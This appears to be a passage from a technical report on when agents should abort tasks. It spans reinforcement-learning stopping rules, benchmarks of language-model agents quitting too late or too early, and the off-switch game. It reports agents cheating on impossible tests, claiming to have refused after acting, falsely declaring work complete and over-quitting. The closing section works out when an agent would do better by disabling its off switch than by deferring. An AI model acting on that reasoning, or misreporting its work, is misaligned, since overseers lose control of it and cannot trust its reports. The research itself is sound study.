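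The first case produces a simple form of quitting. In one test, an agent on a grid can earn 50 or 20 points by reaching one of two goals within three steps, and it loses 1 point for each move. An agent with access to the remaining time stayed where it was when both goals were too far away. An agent without that information walked towards the nearest goal regardless, losing a point with every step. It could not have applied any quitting rule well, because its chance of success depended on the time left.

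In the second case, the consequences come after the episode ends. In the "Last Moment" problem, an agent can wait, which earns 0, or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap with a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy under a deadline is to wait and jump on the final step, so that the episode ends before the trap reduces the agent's score. A migration agent would learn something similar if its training episodes ended as soon as the new system went live. It would collect the reward for switching, and the missing orders would be discovered only after its score was final, so L in the quitting rule would be zero.

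Estimating the value beyond the cut-off corrects this when the agent's task continues past it. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot with this correction in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. Designers must also choose whether to estimate that value when a person cuts an episode short, and a later section covers what the agent then learns about being stopped.

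### Leaving a skill early

So far, stopping has meant giving up the whole task, but agents also stop parts of a task. A skill is a routine of several steps with its own stopping rule, such as "copy the orders table until every row is across". Reinforcement-learning researchers call a skill an "option", a term unrelated to financial options. An agent that uses skills picks one, follows it until the stopping rule applies, and then picks another.

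Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) asked whether the agent should wait for the stopping rule. Suppose it follows some policy for choosing skills. Let Q(s, o) be the value of carrying on with skill o from state s and then following that policy, and let V(s) be the value of choosing afresh in s by the same policy. Now change one thing: the agent drops its current skill whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Their interruption theorem states that the new behaviour is at least as good as the old from every state, and strictly better from any state where the agent could reach such an interruption.

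To see why, suppose first that the agent can interrupt only its current skill and then returns to the old policy. If it never interrupts, nothing changes. If it does, it exchanges Q for the larger V, so on average it does no worse. Repeating the argument for each later skill extends the result to the new behaviour.

This is the abort calculation on a smaller scale, where the abort payoff is the value of the best choice the agent's policy can make once the agent is free. The interruption theorem is also more practical than the result about adding a stop action, because it shows how to improve whatever policy the agent already has, using numbers the agent has already computed. The stop-action result concerns the best possible policy, which the agent may never find.

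In one example, an agent crosses a plane by steering towards landmarks. It takes 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark, but 474 if it drops each one as soon as another is worth more, because it can then cut corners. The best possible route takes 425 steps, so interruption removes 72 percent of the excess with almost no extra computing. In another example, an agent must move a weight and bring it to rest at a target. One skill stops the weight halfway and a second takes it to the end. Completing both skills takes over 200 steps, while skipping the unnecessary halfway stop takes 121.

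These results assume discounted or finite returns. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, proved the same theorem for agents that run forever and maximise their average reward per step. In their test, an agent moving between four rooms earned more reward per step when it could interrupt its skills.

The theorem holds only if the agent's values are correct. If the agent believes that another skill is worth 45 when it is worth 35, it will drop one worth 40 and lose 5. The more alternatives it compares, the more likely it is to overestimate at least one. The theorem also assumes that switching has no drawbacks beyond those already included in the rewards. If the agent has to wipe a half-copied table before starting another, V accounts for that extra work. But the reward usually omits the computing time spent choosing again at every step and the trouble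 for a colleague who had planned around the old order of work.

### Skills that end at every step

Agents that learn their own skills tend to end them too soon, the opposite problem from the agent that never stops. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games to learn both what each skill does and when it ends. Without a penalty for ending a skill, the probability that a skill ended at a given step soon rose to 100 percent, so every skill lasted one step and the agent had no skills in any useful sense.

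This happens because the learning rule changes a skill's chance of ending in a state in proportion to V − Q, the advantage of choosing afresh. If the agent always picks the best skill, V equals the highest Q, so the difference is zero for the best skill and positive for all the others. Learning can therefore raise the chance of ending but never lower it. The reward doesn't counteract this. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that single actions are always enough to express the best policy. Skills exist to make learning and planning faster, which the reward doesn't measure.

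Harb and colleagues therefore charge the agent a deliberation cost, η, each time a skill ends. In the simplest version, learning makes a skill more likely to end only where

Q(s, o) + η < V(s)

which means that choosing afresh has to be better by more than η. If a skill continues with probability κ at each step, the average charge per step is (1 − γκ)η. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose skills end at every step pays the full η each time, while one whose skills continue with probability 0.9 pays about a ninth of that.

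In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent with a deliberation cost kept to one skill along each path and ended it mostly at intersections, where it had a choice to make. In the simplest version, setting the cost (η) to 0.02 raised the agent's scores from 512 to 880 in Amidar, from 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix, from 395 to 430 in Breakout and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But the cost needs careful tuning. At 0.03, the Breakout score fell to 363, below the 395 scored with no cost. In a second version, which also counted future deliberation costs, the agent scored zero in Hero at one setting.

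The gap that η creates is another case of hysteresis. The deliberation cost represents the agent's own effort, while Tewari's stability price represents the losses of people who rely on the plan.

A fixed cost has the further problem that the right size depends on the size of the rewards, and that it goes on discouraging change after the world has changed. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, let the cost vary. For current skill o, the target is

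max{0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)}

where the second maximum is over all the other skills. The cost is large when the current skill is clearly the best and zero when another is at least as good. The agent cannot simply learn this cost by maximising its return, because it would learn to charge itself nothing. A separate part of the training fits the cost to the target.

They tested it on Pinball, in which an agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 episodes they moved the goal. In the next ten episodes, the agent with the adaptive cost reached the goal 52 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent with a fixed cost and 15 percent with an earlier method, which lowers the cost the longer a skill lasts. These are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Over all 250 episodes after the change,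 the success rates were 97, 88 and 89 percent, respectively. When they moved the obstacles instead, the adaptive agent succeeded in all of the first ten episodes, compared with 87 percent with the fixed cost and 74 percent with the earlier method.

A simpler test, again with four rooms, shows that persistence is not good in itself:

| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per skill |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
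| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost that falls as a skill lasts longer | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Adaptive cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The agent that kept using each skill the longest took by far the longest route, and the best agent switched skills about every three steps.

With correct values, the adaptive cost is zero whenever another skill is better, so it never discourages a switch that the interruption theorem would recommend. This is an advantage if the cost is only meant to keep skills from collapsing, but a fault if changing course takes time or effort, because the agent will switch for a tiny gain. A migration agent that has to brief three colleagues after every change of plan needs a cost that reflects the briefing, whatever its other skills are worth. Ammoura and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on ranking the skills correctly, that old estimates can linger after a change,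 and that they have not proved that the learning converges.

### Learning whether a way back exists

The quitting rule depends on how likely the plan is to succeed. An agent can also check whether it could undo its next action. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) built this check into training. The aim was practical, because a robot that learns by trial and error needs somebody to put things back after each attempt, and it stops learning while it waits.

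"Leave No Trace" (Eysenbach et al., 2017) describes an agent that learns two policies. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns everything to the starting position. Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent checks how much reward the reset policy is expected to earn afterwards. If that value is below a threshold, Q_min, the reset policy takes over instead. When the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its value is the probability of getting back. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to do a "hard" reset.

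The agent controls this early abort itself, but the abort does not depend on the task reward. In one test, the forward policy could finish at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. Both goals earned the same task reward, and the reset policy kept the agent away from the inescapable one. An agent whose task reward counts only success could therefore still stop in time, as long as a second reward covers getting back.

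Raising the threshold made the agent more careful. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, a higher threshold cut hard resets by 33 percent with almost the same reward. Compared with the usual method of resetting after every attempt, the pushing agent reached the same reward with half as many hard resets, though it learned more slowly. In the same comparison, a simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and got substantially more reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

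The agent also has to decide when to stop trying to undo something and call a person for a hard reset. The pushing agent used 64 percent fewer hard resets than the usual method when it was allowed one attempt. Allowing four attempts cut the remaining hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but the agent lost up to a quarter of its reward because it spent time on failed attempts without learning anything about the task.

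The estimates behind these aborts can be wrong, especially in states the agent has never seen. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a group of estimators, usually twenty. With only one, the pushing agent failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. In the grid world, an agent that aborted whenever any one estimate fell below a high threshold was so cautious that it stopped exploring.

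Even so, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or one like it, and needed a hard reset. This is tolerable in simulation, where all of these experiments took place, but not for a company with one live database. The method also does not account for what an irreversible action would achieve, so a migration agent with a strict threshold would never delete the old database, however certain it was that the copy was good. And the method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

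Eysenbach and colleagues suggested assigning a penalty to each kind of reset. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* applied the same penalty to every reset and found that agents trained with a larger one generally reset less often. The designer can therefore use the penalty to control how readily the agent gives up, but has to know how large a penalty a reset warrants.

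Later work has mostly tried to make learning without human resets more efficient. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) tests, on eight tasks, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to practise reaching both the goal and the starting position. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how such learning depends on whether the agent can reverse its actions. *ReBound* (2026) applies the idea to fast driving, but uses a fixed controller instead of a learned reset policy to recover the car after a collision. The learned driver gets control back only after the car has gone a set number of steps without another collision. Without that requirement, control could switch between the two at every step, much as the Atari agents switched between their skills.

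## Do language-model agents stop when they should?

An agent that maximises return stops when its reward makes stopping worthwhile, but we can't predict from this when a language model will stop. Developers train language models to imitate human text, then train them further on a mixture of rewards that outsiders rarely see, so we have to find out by experiment. An agent can abort a task it should continue (a false abort) or continue a task it should drop. An agent that always quits would pass a test that counts only the second mistake.

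In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 102 safety evaluations of agents from 2025 and 2026. Only 26 counted a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 grouped agents that ran out of budget with agents that failed. The evidence on stopping therefore comes from a fairly small group of experiments, most of them recent.

### Offering a way out

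*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as a bank account, a smart lock or a hospital's records. The users in these tasks mean no harm but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all his bitcoin to the wallet address in a particular note, but the note contains two addresses.

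Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first was ToolEmu's ordinary set. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked information it needed to act safely, unless it could first safely find out more.

The bare offer raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3 and hardly changed helpfulness. The instructions on when to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The bare offer may have done so little because the agents could already end a task by giving a final answer. In the bitcoin example, the agent with the bare offer noticed both addresses and still sent the money to the first one, while the agent with the fuller instructions stopped and asked.

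| Model | Safety: ordinary → told when to quit | Helpfulness: ordinary → told when to quit | Tasks it quit when told when to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

GPT-5 quit a sixth as often as Claude 4 Sonnet but was almost as safe and nearly twice as helpful. It had less to gain from quitting because its safety score was already 1.78 under the ordinary instructions. An agent that can find a safe way to finish has a higher value of continuing, so it should stop less often. Llama 3.1 70B also quit rarely, even though it lacked this ability. An operator can therefore learn very little from a low quit rate without also knowing how well the agent does when it continues.

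Bonagiri and colleagues' safety score favors agents that quit, because it counts only the risks from an agent's tool calls. An agent that quits before calling any tool gets full marks. Every task also contained a hidden danger, so the experiment could not measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a harmless task. Helpfulness fell little, partly because most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. One medium-sized model, Qwen3-32B, both simulated the tools and did the scoring.

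The option to abort can matter more when the alternative is to cheat. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by taking a dishonest shortcut. Allowing the agent to abort reduced cheating from 54 percent to 9 percent. In ToolEmu, an agent that guesses an address can still appear to have done its job, which may be why simply offering the option changed less there.

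### Telling a sound task from a bad one

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both mistakes with pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound. The other is identical except for a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a file whose data list the year as 2024 when the official registry lists it as 2025. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound task and openly declines the other or asks about it. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random cannot score more than 25 percent.

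None of the 17 models reached 60 percent on the 263 pairs. On average, they handled 80.6 percent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 percent, and was right on 90.5 percent of the sound tasks and 65.4 percent of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, at 59.4 percent, and was the only model that was better at stopping (79.0 percent) than at acting (76.5 percent).

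In 166 of the pairs, the agent could see the reason to stop before it did anything, so stopping meant not starting the task. The other 97 are more like the database migration, because the reason appears during the work. In 74 percent of the cases where agents failed to stop in these pairs, they had already seen the reason in a tool's output and continued anyway, so a better check would not have helped.

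The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. Under the quitting rule, an agent should stop more readily when failure would cause a larger loss. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

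How an agent stops also matters. In 17.8 percent of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong, so nobody would know to take over. In another 2.6 percent, they took the harmful action and then claimed to have refused, which is worse because it gives the user a reason not to check.

Language models wrote these tasks, and one of those models judged the answers, although three human annotators each approved at least 94 percent of a sample of 100 pairs. Some of the required stops are also debatable, because a company might prefer an agent that resolves a small contradiction sensibly to one that stops to ask about it.

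It is clearer that an agent should stop when it lacks a tool the task requires. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several strong models had completed and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and about 95 percent of the 283 that people checked were impossible. The researchers instructed nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. GPT-5.5 still carried on with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6 percent and the small model Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 percent. Carrying on used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as stopping.

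The models were much better at stopping when Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planner and an executor. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8 percent of the impossible tasks. As a planner for another model, it let through only 2.6 or 4.1 percent, depending on the executor. A planner has to work out which tools a task requires before any are used, so it is more likely to notice that one is missing. But a planner that rejected every task would score even better on this measure, so an operator should also check how many feasible tasks the planner rejects.

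*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a stricter separation, in which a second model reads the conversation, but not the agent's private reasoning, and decides whether the user has authorised an action. The agent cannot skip this check, so part of the power to abort moves from the agent to the second model.

### Recognising failure too late

An agent often has to infer from slow progress that it will fail, without a clearer sign such as a missing tool or a contradictory file. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could do this on four kinds of work: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require several searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent working without a spending limit, then replayed the record to the same model and asked at every step how much more it would need to spend, or whether success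 within the budget had become impossible.

In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. For every combination of model and task, underestimates of how much more budget the run would use outnumbered overestimates. On a given task, weaker models tended to make more optimistic predictions.

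Even a late warning can save something. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Steps of successful runs wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
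| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Opus differ mostly in how readily they give up, but Gemini saved more tokens than Sonnet or Qwen with fewer wrong answers, so it judged better when to stop. On the search questions, there were almost no tokens to save because the runs ended within a few steps.

These figures come from questions about records of finished runs. An agent that asked itself the same question mid-run would use tokens to answer it, and might not act on the answer. The savings are also only in computing. If a failed run does lasting damage, as in the migration, a warning in the last fifth of the run may come after the last abort point.

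Some of this judgement is easy to teach. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from Sokoban, its accuracy in telling feasible from impossible cases rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Reinforcement learning without those examples failed because the model either called everything impossible or exploited the reward with malformed answers. The skill did not transfer well, and models trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward when tested on another.

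### Predicting failure from a model's activations

An operator can decide when to stop an agent without asking it. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it works. A separate program decides whether to stop, so this is an outside-held abort.

The program has a gate at each of the first six rounds of a task. At each gate, a logistic regression fitted to earlier runs uses the activations from the end of the agent's latest action to estimate the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate is above the gate's threshold, the program aborts the run.

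False aborts accumulate across the gates. Suppose each gate lets through 98 percent of the runs that would succeed. Two gates together let through 98 percent if they wrongly stop the same runs, but only 96 percent if they stop different ones. Six gates could let through as few as 88 percent. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for recall, the share of would-be successes that survive all the gates. They tried 46,656 combinations of six strictness levels at six gates, and kept the one that saved the most tokens while meeting the target on a separate set of runs.

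In the best case, a crafting game played by the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the gates together saved 60.2 percent of tokens at 90 percent recall and 45.0 percent at 95 percent recall. In the other five combinations of model and task, they saved less at 90 percent recall, down to 24.7 percent. The best single gate in the crafting game saved 40.1 percent at 90 percent recall. Activations were also much more informative than behaviour. In one shopping test at 95 percent recall, using activations saved 41.6 percent of tokens, while a monitor that used only outward signs, such as error messages and the length of the agent's output, saved 9.9 percent.

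A recall of 90 percent means losing one good run in ten, the same false-alarm rate as the check in the migration example. If half of 100 runs would succeed, the gates lose five successes and save the tokens of about 60 average runs, so they are worthwhile if a success is worth less than the tokens of 12 runs. In a game, where the operator can just try again, replacing a lost success should take far fewer than 12 runs, but a half-finished migration is harder to repeat.

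High recall also takes a lot of evidence to prove. If a set of gates kept only 99 percent of good runs, it would pass n good test runs without a false abort with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 299. An operator who wants to promise 99 percent recall with 95 percent confidence therefore needs at least 299 good test runs, and a company that moves its database only once won't have that many.

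The three models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models that companies use for difficult jobs. The operator also needs access to the activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. The formulas and thresholds have to be fitted again for each new kind of task.

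### Throwing good money after bad

People often keep funding a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and a model that learns from human writing could plausibly pick it up. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) uses a classic experiment to test for escalation in o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The model plays a finance executive who puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then learns how that division has done over five years and divides another $20 million between the two.

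When it decided alone, o4-mini showed little sign of escalation. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. By contrast, people in the original experiment gave the most when they were responsible for the bad choice. As an adviser, o4-mini never supported a plan to reinvest in the failing division in 500 trials. But it supported the sensible plan, to switch divisions, in only 12.6 percent of trials, so it may have been rejecting nearly every plan.

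Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, but in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other only advised. The gap might mean that two agreeable models persuade each other to carry on, but the published figures are inconsistent. The average share that went to one of the divisions is given as 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about midway between those figures, but it is given as 0.49. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain until somebody repeats the experiment.

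In a last version, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. The model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues count this as escalation too, but an executive who cares mostly about his own wealth might do the same without any attachment to past spending. His case looks more like that of the agent whose reward includes only part of the damage. Under either interpretation, o4-mini's sound decisions when it worked alone were a poor guide to what it would do in a team or in a role that gave it personal interests to protect.

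### Stopping too soon

On long, open-ended tasks, agents tend to make the opposite mistake, stopping too early. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent can submit work repeatedly and keeps its best score. In 65.6 percent of the runs, the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32 percent of the time allowed. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, 77 percent of runs ended before the 20-hour limit.

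The agent keeps its best score, so its abort payoff is the score it has already reached, and further work can't lower it. If only the score counts, it should never stop early. These agents did stop early, and they could have scored higher by continuing. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

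GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stopped at a median of 21 percent of the time budget, and they gained the least of the seven models per hour allowed but the most per hour worked. Stopping early might suit an operator with expensive computers and many tasks waiting. But the agents don't seem to have weighed the cost of more computing time, since they checked the clock in only 10 percent of runs. They tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score, and in 87 percent of their closing messages they claimed that the work was complete.

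*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the model qwen3.7-max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written down a hypothesis but had not run any experiments. It said it was ready for the next instruction, and it scored zero on the task.

Zheng and colleagues also worked out what a sensible stopping rule would look like. A run that had not improved for a while was less likely to improve at the next step, but when an improvement did come, it was no smaller than usual. Its size depended instead on headroom, the gap between the run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the task. The expected gain from one more step is

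π(x) × μ(g) − c

where π is the chance of an improvement, which falls with the time x since the last one, μ is its expected size, which rises with the headroom g, and c is the price of the step. In one example, two runs of the same model on the same task had both stalled for about a tenth of the budget. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops any stalled run would have ended both.

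In tests of such rules on the recorded runs, starting a fresh attempt whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Adding a stop based on headroom beat the best simple rules by 5.9 and 5.4 points, respectively, when each rule used half the time allowed. Restarting stalled runs did not help. The headroom rule needs other models' scores on the same task, which are available for benchmarks but usually not for a company's new problem.

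Another remedy is to require the agent to show that it has finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a controller that accepts a stop only with supporting evidence. When agents began from unfinished work, they stopped without such evidence in 40 of 66 cases under an ordinary controller and in none of 66 under the stricter one. They completed about as many tasks under the ordinary controller (92 of 132) as under the stricter one (97 of 132).

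Coding agents can also keep working after their patch is already correct, as *Termination Lag* (2026) describes. This wastes tokens, and a later edit may break the correct version. Keeping the best submission, as AutoLab does, protects against that, but only if there is a way to tell which version is best.

### What depends on the task and what on the model

Whether an agent stops too late or too early depends largely on the task. GPT-5.5 carried on with almost a quarter of Cheng and colleagues' impossible tasks, yet it ended 97 percent of its AutoLab runs itself, usually with most of the allotted time unused. Agents may stop when they have something to submit, whatever the value of continuing, which would explain both results. An agent would keep trying at an impossible task because there is no natural point at which to submit anything, and would stop early on an open-ended task because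 every submission is a natural place to stop. Zheng and colleagues' data support this explanation for open-ended tasks, but nobody seems to have tested it for impossible ones.

Task length also affects when agents stop. *SkillHorizon* (2026) strings skills together into tasks of different sizes and examines the final answers that failed. At the 64K workload, only 2.4 percent of these answers came when the agent had done less than a quarter of the work and had more than 60 percent of its budget left. At the 1M workload, 47.5 percent did. A model that stops sensibly on short tests may therefore give up early on a much longer job.

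How often an agent makes a given mistake depends heavily on the model. *WorldLeague* (2026) gave several models the same physical tasks and recorded when they wrongly declared that they had finished. Gemini and a model called Jev did so after a median of 19 and 15 percent of their budgets, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol did so after about 94 to 96 percent. The most demanding part of Cheng and colleagues' test simulates conversations with airline and shop customers. There, GPT-OSS-120B carried on with 25 percent of the impossible tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 99 percent. On simpler tasks that only required calling the right functions, their rates were close, at 26 and 29 percent. A comparison on easy tasks can therefore hide a large difference on hard ones.

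These differences most likely come from how each developer trains its models, so the rates can change with the next release. Model size does not explain the differences. Cheng and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3.5 model was better at recognising impossible tasks than the smallest, but that the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse than the next largest. In Liu and colleagues' test, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

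Four models appear in several of the experiments:

| Model | Carried on with impossible tasks (Cheng) | Stopped correctly, where it could do the sound version (Liu) | Ended its own AutoLab runs (Zheng) | Median AutoLab time used (Zheng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 77.6% | 72% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 65.7% | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 59.8% | 97% | 21% |
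| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.6% | 42.3% | 53% | 95% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most persistent of the four models throughout, which helps it on AutoLab but hurts it elsewhere. The other three, however, can't be ranked on a single scale of persistence. Opus used three times as much of its AutoLab time as GPT-5.5 did, yet was better at stopping when something was wrong with a task. Because an agent that gives up early on long projects may still go ahead with a bad transfer, a company that wants an agent to halt before a harmful step should test whether it does.

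## When an agent gains by letting a human stop it

If an agent can't be relied on to stop itself, someone else has to be able to stop it. A capable agent may be able to prevent that, for instance by revoking an operator's access before starting a risky step. It is less likely to do so if it expects to do better, by its own standards, with the operator in control.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can do better by letting a human stop it if the agent works for her benefit and is unsure what would benefit her. The argument amounts to valuing an abort option that the human holds.

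### The game, move by move

The game concerns a single action, such as switching the company's website to its new database. The action is worth U to the human, and not taking it is worth zero. She knows U but can't write down everything she wants, so the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
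- It can switch itself off. The payoff is zero.
- It can defer, which means that it announces the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of zero.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the designers have given the agent the goal of maximising the human's utility. A human who knows U and chooses well will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. An agent that decides alone has to choose before it knows U, so it can expect only max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of the human's abort option:

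E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This has the same form as Fisher's formula for the planner who waits for news before developing a tract of land, with the human's decision as the news, and it can't be negative for the same reason.

Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. It then thinks the action is probably good, with a 31 percent chance that it is harmful. For a normal distribution,

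E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. This comes to 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698. Acting alone is worth 0.5, so the option is worth 0.198, and the agent should leave the switch alone.

If the mean is −0.5, an agent deciding alone would switch itself off and get zero. Deferring is again worth 0.198, this time because the human may approve an action the agent would have dropped. So the agent has no reason to switch itself off before asking.

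The gain depends on the human basing her choice on whether the action is good. If lightning sometimes hit the switch, an agent that waited for it would get U when the switch wasn't hit and zero when it was, regardless of whether the action was good. On average, the agent would do no better than by choosing whichever of acting or stopping has the higher expected value.

### When the human makes mistakes

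Now let the human choose wrongly with probability e, whatever the action is worth. If she always chose wrongly, deferring would be worth E[min(U, 0)], which is 0.5 − 0.698 = −0.198. In general it is worth

(1 − e) × 0.698 − e × 0.198 = 0.698 − 0.896e

This is less than 0.5 when e is above about 22 percent. If the human errs more often than that, the agent serves her better by acting without asking.

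People probably make most of their mistakes in close cases, so assuming a fixed error rate may be too harsh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With the same belief about U, the agent breaks even at β = 1. The human then allows 45 percent of actions worth −0.2 but only 12 percent of those worth −2. Overall, she is wrong about 31 percent of the time. The agent can therefore tolerate more mistakes if most are small. Conversely, an operator who spots trivial faults but misses disasters deserves less deference than her error rate suggests.

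Their example of a human who should not have the off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. They found that five numbers settle the agent's choice: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, and the human's chances of choosing correctly in each case. Let h be the probability that she stops a bad action and f the probability that she wrongly stops a good one. With a slip in the printed formula corrected, deferring is better than acting when

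(1 − p)hL > pfG

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is the gain she throws away. Deferring is the best choice overall only if it is also better than switching off, which requires p(1 − f)G > (1 − p)(1 − h)L.

The half-way check in the database migration followed the same rule. If an engineer were as accurate as that check, an agent that shares all the company's goals would gain the same 27.45 by letting the engineer decide whether to stop the migration.

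Needless stops give the agent a reason to go around the human. If she never stops a good action, f is zero, and deferring is better than acting even if she misses most of the bad ones. An operator who stops an agent whenever she feels uneasy may teach it, if it learns from her record, that her decisions carry little information.

### Why certainty removes the gain

The option is valuable only because the agent might be wrong about U. If the mean stays at 0.5 and the agent becomes more certain, the gain shrinks quickly:

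| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Gain over acting alone | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.073 | 0.573 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else.

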